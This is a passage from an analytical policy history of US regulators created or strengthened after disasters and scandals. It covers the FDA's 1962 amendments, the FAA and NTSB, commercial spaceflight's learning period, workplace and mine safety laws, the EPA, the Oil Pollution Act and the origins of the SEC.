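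Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, lists the main changes. Companies now had to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA, which could order changes or stop a trial. This addressed the danger thalidomide had exposed. Congress also removed the time limit on the FDA's decision, so a company could no longer begin selling a drug because the FDA had missed its deadline. This restored the stronger rule in Copeland's first bill of 1937, and it had some connection to thalidomide, since Kelsey had to keep finding grounds for delay.

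The third change, proof of efficacy, had almost no connection to the thalidomide disaster. A company now had to show that a drug did what the company claimed, as well as that it was safe. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so this test would not have kept it off the market. Kefauver had wanted the requirement because he thought patients were paying too much for useless drugs, but it won the votes to pass because of a disaster about safety. The amendments did little about drug prices, which had been his original subject.

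The 1962 change may have been smaller in practice than on paper. A 1977 essay on drug regulation, hosted by the Cato Institute, cites an FDA commissioner's account of how the agency weighed effectiveness even before 1962. It is hard to judge whether a drug with serious side effects is safe without considering its benefits.

### The cost of the 1962 rules

The economist Peltzman asked whether consumers had gained from the amendments. From 1951 to 1962, an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before) reached the American market each year. The average fell to 16.1 for 1963 to 1970. Other new products, mostly combinations of existing drugs, fell from about 298 a year to 94.

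To find out how much of the decline to blame on the law, he estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. He assumed that they want a certain total number of drugs on the market, N*, which rises with prescription sales and spending on doctors. Each year they close a fraction k of the gap between that total and the number already available, N, so the number of new drugs is:

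n = k(N* − N)

Peltzman estimated k at about 0.67 from data for 1948 to 1962, meaning that if companies wanted 60 more drugs than existed, they would introduce about 40 that year. With sales figures from after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, some 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

He next compared the money that patients no longer wasted on ineffective drugs with the value of the good drugs that never appeared, and found that the losses were much larger. He estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all American spending on drugs.

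A common reply is that the decline began too early for the amendments to have caused it. The number of new chemical entities had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman attributes this fall to market conditions, and his equation predicts a recovery that never came, so his result depends on that prediction being right. He fitted the equation to only fifteen years of data, and it includes no measure of how many promising compounds were left to find. Thalidomide could also have made companies more cautious even without a new law.

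In 1960 and 1961, 1.13 times as many new drugs came onto the American market as the British one. From 1966 to 1971, only 0.52 times as many did. If science had run out of easy discoveries, both countries should have suffered about equally. The American rules therefore probably caused a large part of the decline in new American drugs, but the claim that they caused all of it is much less secure.

Critics also object to what Peltzman counted. He left the effects on safety to a longer study, so the article's 5 to 10 per cent figure does not include the benefit of any disasters that the amendments may have prevented. His method also cannot separate the efficacy requirement from the new controls on human trials, which passed at the same time and also made development slower and more expensive. The fall in combination products is ambiguous too, since Kefauver had wanted fewer minor variants.

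The 1977 essay reports that officials and other policy specialists gave such studies an "exceedingly chilly reception". It finds no obvious way to settle whether the FDA approves drugs too readily or rejects them too readily, partly because the answer depends on how people value different risks. Approving a bad drug also draws more political attention than losing a good one, because a child harmed by a bad drug can be identified, while a patient who dies because a company never developed a good one usually cannot. A focusing event is unlikely to draw attention to such unidentified deaths, which may be one reason Congress kept the efficacy rule.

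Economists have continued to use Peltzman's approach. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that easier entry for generic drugs after 2017 lowered prices, which more than offset some lost innovation, and that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits. Both findings support his view that regulatory delay is expensive. They provide little evidence about Kefauver's proposal to require proof that drugs work, because vaccine makers in 2020 still had to show in large trials that their products worked.

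## Air safety in the United States and the spaceflight rule that waits for an accident

Makers of patent medicines fought the 1938 drug law for five years, but the early American aviation industry asked for regulation. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926 at the urging of industry leaders. According to a history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), they believed that the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. The companies wanted the public to trust them to fly safely. The Act told the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Federal officials therefore had binding powers over aviation three decades before the collision that people usually credit with creating the FAA.

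By the early 1950s, several bodies shared responsibility for air safety. The Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), in the Department of Commerce, enforced them and ran civil air traffic control, while the Air Force, Army and Navy ran their own systems. A coordinating committee was supposed to keep track of them all. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* quotes one participant, the retired general Elwood Quesada, calling the committee an "abortive conglomerate of conflicting interest".

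### A study already under way

In January 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired President Eisenhower's committee on government organisation, complained that "no one has taken a really good look" at the country's future air transport problems. His committee brought in William Barclay Harding, an investment banker, to lead a preliminary study. Harding's group found that the airspace was already overcrowded, and in December it recommended a much larger study led by someone with a national reputation. Eisenhower gave the job to Edward Curtis, a retired general, in February 1956. On 25 June a House subcommittee interested in Harding's report began hearings on air traffic control, the coming of commercial jets and the organisation of the agencies.

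Five days later a Trans World Airlines Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both crews were flying in airspace with little traffic under visual flight rules, which relied on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. The FAA (2022) counts 65 mid-air collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955, so specialists already knew about the danger. But this was the country's deadliest civil air disaster up to that time, and officials and the public learned of it at the same time, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires.

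Before the collision, the main worry had been congestion. Eisenhower (1958) wrote in *Special Message to the Congress* that the collision gave "dramatic support" to the view that even in quieter airspace the separation of aircraft should not depend on chance or on pilots' eyesight. The CAA's funds for airway facilities rose from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $75 million in fiscal 1957, after several years of flat or falling budgets, and its total budget doubled over the following two years. Fiscal 1957 began the day after the collision, so Congress may have decided on part of the first increase beforehand.

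The collision also hurried Curtis. In April 1957, before finishing his full plan, he sent Eisenhower an interim report that proposed a temporary Airways Modernization Board to develop and choose air traffic equipment for civil and military use. The Cabinet approved the proposal two days later. Eisenhower signed the Airways Modernization Act on 14 August, and Eno finds that its text matched Curtis's recommended bill almost word for word.

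Curtis delivered his final report in May, while Congress was still considering the first one. In it he warned of "a crisis in the making". He expected take-offs and landings to grow from 65 million a year in 1956 to 115 million in 1975. Engineers had designed the existing control system two decades earlier, for aircraft that flew at about 160 miles per hour. He recommended an independent Federal Aviation Agency to manage the airspace for both civil and military aircraft.

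Congress wrote this recommendation into the 1957 Act. It asked for a plan for the new agency by 15 January 1959 and set the temporary board to expire in June 1960. In November the airlines' trade association also endorsed an independent agency. The proposal therefore had a published design, a deadline and industry support before the collisions of 1958.

The rules for pilots changed more slowly than the plans for the agency. In December 1957 the CAA designated all airspace at or above 24,000 feet over the continental United States as a control area. But in good weather pilots could still fly there under visual rules, and controllers could not guarantee that they would stay clear of airliners. The two aircraft that collided over the Grand Canyon had been at 21,000 feet, below the new control area.

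### Two more collisions in 1958

On 21 April 1958 an Air Force fighter hit a United airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. On 20 May a military training jet hit a Capital Airlines plane over Brunswick, Maryland, killing 12. The next day Senator Mike Monroney and Representative Oren Harris introduced identical bills to create the Federal Aviation Agency, and within another day 33 senators had cosponsored the legislation. Most of the text was probably written before the second collision, since anyone is unlikely to have drafted a bill of that scope overnight.

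Eisenhower had intended to send Congress his own recommendations in January 1959, early in its next session, but he told Congress that the Maryland collision had made the need too urgent to wait. The administration asked for a two-week delay before testifying, and Quesada, who had succeeded Curtis as the president's adviser, used the time to go through the Senate bill line by line. He wanted the agency to answer to the president rather than to Congress, and to have a place for military officers. Congress accepted most of his changes. Both houses passed the bill by voice vote, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958, three months after Monroney introduced it.

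*Air Law*, a legal commentary on the new statute, judged that the studies had come first but that it took several tragedies "to awaken Congress and the nation" to the need for immediate action. The two collisions of 1958 fit this account. They came a year after Curtis had proposed the agency, so they could have affected little except when the law passed. The Grand Canyon collision could have affected more, because it happened before Curtis wrote his proposal. But Harding's group had already found the same congestion, and Curtis's traffic forecasts did not depend on any accident.

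The 1958 collisions may also have weakened the armed forces' resistance to sharing control of the airspace. The Grand Canyon collision involved two airliners, but in both 1958 collisions a military jet hit an airliner. Three days after the Maryland collision, the services voluntarily cut back some of their flying, and in June the Defense Department's representative spoke in favor of the new agency in Cabinet. The 1958 collisions also led to a binding rule, which the Grand Canyon collision had not. On 28 May the Civil Aeronautics Board allowed the CAA to ban visual flight on chosen routes between 17,000 and 35,000 feet, whatever the weather, and the CAA designated the first five routes on 15 June.

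The Federal Aviation Agency took over the CAA's staff and organisation, so it was able to begin full operations on 31 December 1958, only four months after the Act. It could make safety rules, suspend or revoke certificates, and control military as well as civil flights. Congress also told it to promote aviation, which gave its head a reason to care about the industry's growth as well as safety.

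One of the agency's early safety campaigns followed an incident in which nobody died. In February 1959 a Pan American jet dived from 35,000 feet to 6,000 over the Atlantic while its captain was out of the cockpit. In April the agency began strictly enforcing an existing rule that crew members stay at their stations. It did not prevent the next large collision, in December 1960, when two airliners hit each other over Brooklyn, killing all 128 people aboard and others on the ground. According to an FAA history, investigators found that one aircraft had flown beyond its assigned airspace. The agency then imposed a speed limit near airports and required pilots flying on instruments to report broken navigation or radio equipment.

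### An investigator that cannot give orders

Curtis had wanted the new agency to investigate accidents as well as write the rules, but Congress left investigation with the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1958 Act. Eisenhower had argued that a body with no immediate responsibility for traffic control or airworthiness should determine the causes of accidents.

The NTSB inherited this work through a government reorganisation. The Department of Transportation Act of 1966 brought the transport agencies together in a new department, where the Federal Aviation Agency became the Federal Aviation Administration. State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives* records that the NTSB opened on 1 April 1967 with 185 staff from the Board's Bureau of Safety, which dated from 1940. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* traces the agency's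 origins to the accident investigations that Congress ordered in 1926.

Although the NTSB is best known for studying disasters, it was created through an administrative merger. This put it in the same department as the FAA, which it often had to investigate. An encyclopedia entry, *National Transportation Safety Board*, gives this conflict of interest as the reason Congress made the board fully independent in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which took effect in April 1975.

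The NTSB is an advisory body in the terms used here. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It then recommends changes, but it cannot order an airline or the FAA to adopt them. In 2017 the trade magazine ISHN reported that the NTSB had made more than 14,500 recommendations in fifty years and that more than 80 per cent had led to favourable action.

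That is a high rate for a body without enforcement powers, though the figure comes from publicity for the NTSB's anniversary. It counts a trivial recommendation the same as one that would have prevented a crash, and it does not show how long the changes took. A board that depends on persuasion may also avoid proposing what nobody will accept. In aviation, the NTSB's advice at least goes to a regulator that can turn it into binding rules.

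### Which crashes changed the rules

Specialists were already familiar with the threat of terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Birkland found that the attacks mainly created an opportunity to adopt existing policy ideas, many of which became law. The exception was cockpit security, where he saw some real innovation. The 1958 Act has a similar history, in which collisions hastened the adoption of a plan that Curtis had already published.

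He also doubts that official inquiries after disasters always lead to learning. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, he warns that people prefer simple explanations and deflect blame from the powerful, and that reports can turn into "fantasy rhetoric". He thinks learning is possible even in the rush after an event if officials organise the investigation to avoid these predictable errors. A permanent investigator such as the NTSB has an advantage here because its staff and methods are in place before an accident, when no one yet has a particular culprit to protect.

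Critics call the FAA a "tombstone agency". Lutte and Bowen tested that label in *The FAA* by comparing the agency's rulemaking, inspections and enforcement before and after six catastrophic airline accidents. Activity rose after accidents in the United States and fell after accidents abroad. Airlines around the world fly many of the same aircraft, so if the agency were responding only to technical lessons, foreign crashes should have prompted nearly as much activity as domestic ones. The difference suggests that domestic attention matters a good deal. But six accidents is a very small sample, and more inspections do not necessarily make flying safer.

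Deliberate attacks on aviation have had similarly uneven effects, with some transforming security policy and others hardly affecting it. The thesis *Policy change in aviation security, Canada and the United States, 1985-2005* finds that the largest changes followed big, ingenious attacks on the state by known perpetrators who could plausibly do the same again. The number of deaths was therefore only part of the explanation, since the public also had to believe that the danger would return.

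### A ban that lasts until a date or an accident

The FAA also oversees commercial spaceflight, but Congress has largely barred it from setting safety standards to protect the people on board. Under a 2004 law, the FAA licenses launches and re-entries, and operators must show that they will not endanger people or property outside the vehicle. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the FAA can also require crew training and equipment to put out a cabin fire, because these protect the public below. For passengers, companies must disclose the risks and warn that the government has not certified the spacecraft.

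Supporters call the ban a "learning period". It has a trigger clause, a device some people have also proposed for AI. The Alliance for Space Development's *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent* summarises the clause as allowing regulation "in the event of a serious or fatal injury during flight", or after a close call. The FAA may then restrict the design feature or operating practice that contributed to the event, but it may not use the event as grounds for general safety standards.

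The clause is better than a law that requires deaths, because a close call is enough for the FAA to act. But each dangerous design must still fail, or nearly fail, with people on board before the FAA can use the clause to forbid it, even if an agency engineer has already spotted a fatal flaw in the drawings.

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* notes that a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed one crew member and injured another. The following year, Congress extended the learning period by eight years. The victims were company employees, and the death of a paying passenger might have alarmed lawmakers more, but the case shows that a fatal accident does not automatically end the learning period.

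The original ban was to last eight years, until December 2012. Congress has since moved the end date at least seven times. In 2012 it extended the ban to October 2015, and in 2015 to October 2023. Short extensions followed, to 1 January, 8 March and 11 May 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2024) records a further extension to 1 January 2025, and the FAA's *Human Space Flight* now gives the expiry date as 1 January 2028.

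Supporters of the ban argue that the industry is too young for standards. Companies fly few people in very different vehicles, so a rule based on one design could hold back a safer one. This is Collingridge's difficulty of acting too early, and the argument is serious where nobody knows which designs will last. Supporters also say that passengers have agreed to take the risk. The Alliance for Space Development has asked for the ban to last at least eight more years and wants to keep informed consent indefinitely.

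When the issue came up in 2023 and 2024, the FAA disagreed, holding that both it and the companies were ready to move towards regulation (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Major industry groups replied that the industry needed more time to mature. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has defined what the industry must learn before the period can end. The FAA published a list of proposed indicators of readiness in 2017, but it has acknowledged that they lack "specific and measurable metrics", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*.

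The safety record cannot settle the question either. No passenger, government astronaut or member of the public had died on a commercial human spaceflight by May 2025, but GAO figures show only 38 commercial operations with people aboard from 2018 to 2023. Even if each had carried a 2 per cent risk of a fatal accident, there would have been a 46 per cent chance of no fatal accidents. The small number of flights also weakens informed consent, because a company that has flown so rarely cannot tell its customers how likely they are to die.

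If Congress lets the ban lapse, the FAA may begin proposing passenger safety standards on 1 January 2028. In 2023 it estimated that a final rule would take about five years, so a rule begun in 2028 would be finished in about 2033. In April 2023 the FAA set up a committee with industry to prepare recommendations. The committee missed its October 2024 deadline and had published nothing by January 2025. GAO also found that the FAA was struggling to hire staff. If a passenger died before the standards were in place, the FAA could ban the part or practice that had failed, but its rules would still not cover the other hazards on board.

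## Workplace and environmental regulators

On 25 March 1911 a fire broke out at the Triangle Waist Company, a blouse manufacturer on the top three floors of a ten-storey building in New York City. Most workers on the eighth and tenth floors got out. Those on the ninth found exits locked and doors blocked by machinery, and the fire department's ladders reached only the seventh floor. The fire killed 146 people, most of them young women. The owners had refused to install sprinklers, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Our History*.

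New York's legislature responded to the fire by ordering an investigation of almost every danger in the state's factories.

### From the Triangle fire to a labour code

More than 100,000 people joined a procession on 5 April for those killed in the Triangle fire. Reformers formed a Committee on Safety, which lobbied for an official inquiry. A fire in the state capitol a few days after the Triangle fire had made legislators more receptive, and on 30 June they created the Factory Investigating Commission. It could inspect factories, make witnesses testify under oath and propose laws, but it could not order an employer to change anything. The Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission* describes its work.

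The commission's chief counsel, Abram Elkus, said at its first hearing that insanitary conditions were a "less obvious but greater menace" than fire. Over two years, the commission heard 472 witnesses and its staff investigated 3,385 workplaces. Only 41 of the 359 chemical plants they visited had fans to remove poisonous gases and dust. The state would probably not have paid for these inspections without the fire.

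The New York State Factory Investigating Commission (1915) listed the laws that resulted, beginning with the registration of factories and medical examinations for children. The Department of Labor counts 20 new safety and health laws. PBS counts 33, apparently because it includes other rules on employing women and children. Robert Wagner, the majority leader of the state senate, chaired the commission, and Al Smith, another powerful legislator, was vice-chairman. The historian Richard Greenwald told the writer Patrick Kiger that the proposals became law because leaders of Tammany Hall, New York City's Democratic party machine, ran the commission.

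Some of the ideas predated the fire. Massachusetts had required fire exits and machine guards in 1877, and nine states had factory inspectors by 1890, according to *The Job Safety Law of 1970* by the Labor Department historian Judson MacLaury. But the commission drafted its bills after the fire and based them on its own evidence. The Triangle fire therefore influenced both the content and the timing of the laws, which makes it a stronger case of a disaster causing regulation than the collisions that preceded the FAA.

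Employers fought back after the legislature removed a sympathetic governor in 1913. They called the new code costly and impractical. Their allies passed several bills to weaken it, but the next governors let only one become law. The commission was temporary, and the existing state labor department enforced the rules.

### Coal mines before and after Farmington

Coal miners waited much longer for federal protection. In 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 of them, more than twice as many people as the Triangle fire. Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910, but the law expressly denied its staff authority to inspect mines. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* describes how slowly Congress added powers.

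| Year | What federal law provided for coal mines |
|---|---|
| 1910 | Research into accidents, with no right to inspect |
| 1941 | A right to enter and inspect mines, but no safety rules |
| 1947 | Safety standards that lasted one year and carried no penalties |
| 1952 | Orders to withdraw miners from imminent danger, in underground mines with at least 15 workers |
| 1966 | The same protection in small underground mines |
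| 1969 | Fines for every violation, limits on coal dust, and inspection of surface mines |

The 1952 law followed an explosion that killed 119 miners in Illinois, and Congress aimed it at accidents that killed many people at once. It seems to have reduced deaths from such accidents. The House Committee on Education and Labor's *House Report No. 91-563* (1969) quotes the Secretary of the Interior as saying that the death rate from major disasters had fallen by about half since 1952. The overall death rate had not improved since 1947, because most deaths occurred in accidents that killed one to three miners, which the law hardly covered.

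The same report contains some of the best evidence that binding powers improve compliance. Inspectors could enforce some safety rules but not others. The director of the Bureau of Mines said that companies obeyed nearly all the enforceable rules, but that large mines followed the unenforceable ones about 65 per cent of the time. Small mines followed them 33 per cent of the time in one state and 7 per cent in another. The director wanted more powers for his agency, which gave him a reason to exaggerate, and the unenforceable rules may have been harder to follow, but neither is likely to explain so large a gap.

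On 11 September 1968, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a much stronger coal mine safety law in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1968). It would have let officials write new safety standards without returning to Congress, set limits on coal dust, fine violators, and inspect the working face of the mine, where nearly half of fatal accidents happened. Congress adjourned without passing it. On 20 November, an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. President Richard Nixon sent Congress a similar proposal the following March and signed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act on 30 December 1969.

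Johnson had sent his bill so late in the session that its failure shows little about its chances the next year. The explosion may have mattered more in keeping the law strong than in getting it passed. Lobbying by coal operators had seriously weakened every earlier attempt, according to e-WV, an online encyclopedia of West Virginia. Johnson's letter did not include one important provision, payments to miners disabled by black lung disease. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *President Nixon Signs Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* reports that this provision followed a campaign in which 40,000 miners went on strike.

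Coal mining deaths fell from 260 in 1970 to 16 in 2014, according to MSHA's *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*. Changes in mining methods contributed to the fall, so it was not entirely due to the 1969 law. The Bureau of Mines was responsible for both enforcing the law and developing mineral resources, so in 1973 the government moved enforcement to a separate agency. Congress transferred enforcement to the Department of Labor in 1977.

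### Hawks Nest and Texas City

Two other industrial disasters killed far more people than Triangle or Farmington without producing a comparable regulator. In 1930 and 1931, workers dug a tunnel at Hawks Nest, West Virginia, for a subsidiary of the chemical company Union Carbide. The rock was rich in silica, and dry drilling filled the air with dust that gave the men silicosis, a disease that scars the lungs. A congressional inquiry in 1936 heard that 476 had died. The physician Martin Cherniack later estimated 764 deaths.

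Many states responded by extending workers' compensation to silicosis, but no federal agency gained the power to limit dust in workplaces generally. Compensation helped some sick workers and their families but did much less to prevent illness because, as MacLaury explains, insurance premiums were too low to make safety improvements worth the cost. The Hawks Nest workers, most of them Black migrants, died over months and years, often after leaving the area, so the public did not learn of the disaster all at once.

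On 16 April 1947, a cargo of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded aboard a ship in the harbour at Texas City, Texas, and a second ship exploded the next day. Nearly 600 people died. The disaster was as sudden as the Triangle fire. It led to stricter handling of the fertiliser, but Congress did not create a regulator for chemical plants or for workplaces.

The federal government had arranged for the fertiliser to be produced for export, and much of the argument was therefore about whether it should pay the victims. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1953, but Congress voted to compensate them two years later. An agency to prevent further explosions would have been a separate demand, and it had no sponsor as well placed as Wagner had been in New York.

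### OSHA's failed first bill

MacLaury traces the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, to a broad concern about industrial disease. No single disaster led to its creation. In 1965 the Public Health Service warned that a new chemical entered workplaces every 20 minutes and that evidence strongly linked work to cancer. The main union federation pressed President Johnson to act. The Department of Labor and the Department of Health, Education and Welfare both wanted to run the new programme, and by late 1966 they were deadlocked.

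Uranium miners' deaths helped end the dispute. In 1967 the public learned that almost a hundred miners had died of lung cancer since the 1940s, although the government had known since 1947 that radiation in the mines was dangerous. The day after the Federal Radiation Council failed to agree on a radiation limit, the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, imposed one under an existing law on government contractors. The White House budget office then chose his department's plan for all workplaces.

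Johnson sent the plan to Congress in January 1968, citing more than 14,000 deaths at work each year. The bill would have allowed the Secretary of Labor to set safety standards and send inspectors into workplaces unannounced. Business groups, led by the US Chamber of Commerce, opposed it. The Labor Department damaged its own case with a booklet of gruesome accident photographs, many of them 20 to 30 years old. The bill never came to a vote.

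Nixon proposed a weaker version in August 1969, with a five-member board in charge. The Chamber of Commerce supported it, partly because it now expected some law to pass. Unions still wanted the Department of Labor to be in charge. Under the eventual compromise, the department would write and enforce the rules, and a separate commission would hear employers' appeals. Nixon signed the law on 29 December 1970.

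OSHA began work on 28 April 1971. It could start so soon because it grew out of the existing Bureau of Labor Standards, according to MacLaury's *The Occupational Safety and Health Administration*. *A Short History of Private and Public Activities* reports that OSHA also borrowed many of its first rules from private standards.

During the final negotiations, Congress removed a clause that would have let the Secretary close a plant in imminent danger. Federal coal inspectors could already order miners out in such cases. Congress had granted that power after the Illinois explosion, so mining disasters probably explain part of the difference, but coal mining was also far more dangerous than most work.

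### The EPA and the burning river

Nixon assembled the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mostly from existing offices. In July 1970 he sent Congress a reorganisation plan that would take effect unless either chamber rejected it. The plan gave the EPA responsibility for water pollution from the Department of the Interior, air pollution from the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, and pesticide registration from the Department of Agriculture, along with the work of the Federal Radiation Council. The EPA opened on 2 December, and major laws on air in 1970 and water in 1972 greatly strengthened its powers.

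Popular histories often begin with two events of 1969. In January an offshore oil well blew out near Santa Barbara, California. Congressman Walter Jones recalled in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989) that Americans saw the polluted beaches on television at home. In June oil and debris on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire. The fire lasted less than half an hour and caused roughly $50,000 in damage.

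The Cuyahoga River had burned many times before 1969. A fire in 1952 did more than a million dollars of damage but attracted little national attention, and when *Time* magazine covered the 1969 fire, it printed a photograph of the 1952 fire. The later fire drew more attention mainly because the public had become more concerned about pollution. Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, *Silent Spring*, had appeared in 1962, Congress had been expanding federal pollution programmes since the mid-1960s, and Cleveland's voters had approved $100 million to clean up their river the year before the 1969 fire. The events of 1969 strengthened an environmental movement that was already succeeding.

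The Santa Barbara oil spill had a clearer effect on a narrower law, the Water Quality Improvement Act of 1970, which Congress passed after that spill and others. The Act made polluters liable for federal clean-up costs. Jones notes that it capped a shipowner's liability at $14 million and did not compensate people who lost income because of a spill.

### Bhopal and the right to know

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The company also made the gas at Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of other chemicals in August 1985 sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, when some states and cities already had similar laws. The Act required companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they stored, and many factories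 to report how much they released each year. It also provided for emergency plans, but it did not limit what a factory could store or release.

*The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a legal article, presents Bhopal and the 1986 Act as part of a regular pattern in which an environmental crisis prompts Congress to legislate. Its other examples are the Love Canal toxic waste scandal and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. All three crises led to laws, but Texas City does not fit the pattern.

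### Fourteen years of oil spill bills

Congress passed the right-to-know law as part of a bill to renew Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. The House had attached its plan for oil spills to the same bill, but the Senate insisted on removing the plan, which was by then more than ten years old.

In July 1975 the Ford administration sent Congress a draft law to compensate the victims of oil spills. Spillers would pay up to a limit, and a fund financed by the oil industry would cover the rest. Jones, who chaired one of the House committees responsible for the bill, counts five Congresses in which the House passed some version of it. The Senate passed a version twice. The main obstacle was disagreement over whether the federal law should replace the states' own liability rules and clean-up funds.

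Several large spills did not settle that question. In December 1976 the Argo Merchant ran aground off Massachusetts and leaked about 8.5 million gallons of oil. The Amoco Cadiz spilled 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, about six times as much as the Exxon Valdez later would. In 1980 the House attached the oil provisions to the original Superfund bill, which Congress was rushing through after Love Canal, but negotiators dropped them. For over a decade, a drafted bill and a series of disasters were not enough to get the provisions enacted.

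Congress made some progress before 1989. In 1986 it approved a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to pay for the fund, on condition that it passed a liability law by September 1987, a deadline it later moved to the end of 1990. On 16 March 1989 Jones introduced yet another bill, H.R. 1465. Eight days later the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline by NOAA, the federal ocean agency.

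Congress still took seventeen months to pass a law. Three more spills happened within about a day in June. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* reported that in November the House voted to let states keep stricter liability laws, rejecting the approach Jones had favoured and ending the oldest dispute. The bill then stalled while the two chambers negotiated. Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, suggested that new accidents off New York and Galveston might revive it. Both chambers approved the final text unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990.

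| Subject | Proposals before the spill | Oil Pollution Act of 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation fund | Financed by the oil industry, at $200 million in the 1976 bill | Financed by the oil industry, at up to $1 billion for each spill |
| Spillers' liability | Up to $60 million for a tanker in the 1987 House bill | Much higher limits |
| State liability laws | Overridden in most House bills, preserved in the Senate's 1986 bill | Preserved |
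| Double hulls | A separate proposal, abandoned after 1978 | Required on new tankers, with older ships phased out |

### What the Exxon Valdez added

A double hull is a second steel skin around the ship, with a gap between it and the oil. Engineers had long understood the idea, and the Office of Technology Assessment examined it in a 1975 study for Congress, *Oil Transportation by Tankers*. In January 1975, Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a bill to require double bottoms, which protect only the underside. President Jimmy Carter also supported them, but at an international conference in 1978 only France voted with the United States. Congress then hesitated to impose costs on American ships that foreign competitors would avoid. The Seattle Times' *Battle in Congress* (1989) reported that nobody introduced further legislation on the subject until the Alaskan spill.

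Even after the spill, the Senate voted 51 to 48 in August 1989 to set aside an amendment requiring double hulls on large new tankers (League of Conservation Voters, *Oil Tanker Double Hulls*). The House adopted a requirement that autumn, and in February 1990 it voted 376 to 37 to tell its negotiators to insist on it (Los Angeles Times (1990)). The liability provisions would probably have become law eventually, since Congress had already approved a tax to finance them. Double hulls had no such support before the spill, so they are the provision most likely to have resulted from it.

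A Coast Guard official estimated that a double bottom would have reduced the spill by 25 to 60 per cent, but added that the same design could have led to a larger spill in a collision with another ship (Los Angeles Times (1989)).

The amount of oil that vessels spilled in American waters fell between 1991 and 1995, but double hulls cannot explain the decline. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) notes that the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 did not force the first single-hull ships out of service until 1995. It attributes part of the decline to shipowners' fear of the cost of a spill and to the Act's liability provisions. Those provisions, which came from earlier bills, probably did more to reduce spills in those years than the double-hull requirement did.

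Double hulls had a larger effect later, and well beyond the United States. The U.S. government had failed to persuade other countries in 1978, but by 1990 it was prepared to exclude single-hull ships from most of its ports, and international rules soon followed. In 1998 the Council expected nearly all of the world's oil tankers to have double hulls by about 2020. It estimated that building and running such a fleet for twenty years would cost an extra $30 billion, or about 10 cents per barrel carried.

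The Council also found that some of the new tankers had a single cargo tank stretching from side to side. In an accident, they would spill about twice as much oil on average as double-hull ships with divided tanks. Four of the nineteen double-hull designs that the Council analysed could become unstable while loading or unloading, a problem like the one aboard the Eastland. All of these ships could comply with the existing design rules, which engineers had written for single hulls.

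## Financial regulators after crashes and scandals

Congress created three of the main American financial regulators after a crash or a scandal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) followed the stock market crash of 1929, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) followed the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) followed the financial crisis of 2008. Finance is one of the few fields where researchers have statistically tested the link between scandals and laws across many countries and two centuries.

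### From the 1929 crash to the SEC

Nearly five years passed between the crash of October 1929 and the law that created the SEC in June 1934. The idea of regulating the market was much older. In 1911 Kansas began vetting securities before they could be sold, and most other states followed. In 1913 a House inquiry into the power of the New York banks recommended federal rules for stock exchanges, but a Senate bill based on its report failed the next year.

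Herbert Hoover, president until March 1933, wanted the New York Stock Exchange to reform itself. Share prices fell until the summer of 1932, when the main index had lost almost nine-tenths of its value. The Senate Banking Committee opened an inquiry in the spring of 1932, largely because Hoover suspected speculators of deliberately driving prices down, but the inquiry achieved little at first. In March 1932, the business empire of Ivar Kreuger, a Swedish match manufacturer with many American investors, had begun to collapse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals?* notes that people often see the American securities laws as a reaction to his failure as well as to the Depression.

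In January 1933 the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, as counsel for its inquiry. In February he questioned Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank, which had sold its customers Latin American bonds despite warnings from its own staff. Mitchell also admitted selling shares to his wife at a loss to avoid income tax, and he resigned within days. A few months later J. P. Morgan Jr acknowledged that he had paid no income tax for 1931 and 1932. Much of what Pecora uncovered was legal, which strengthened the argument for new laws.

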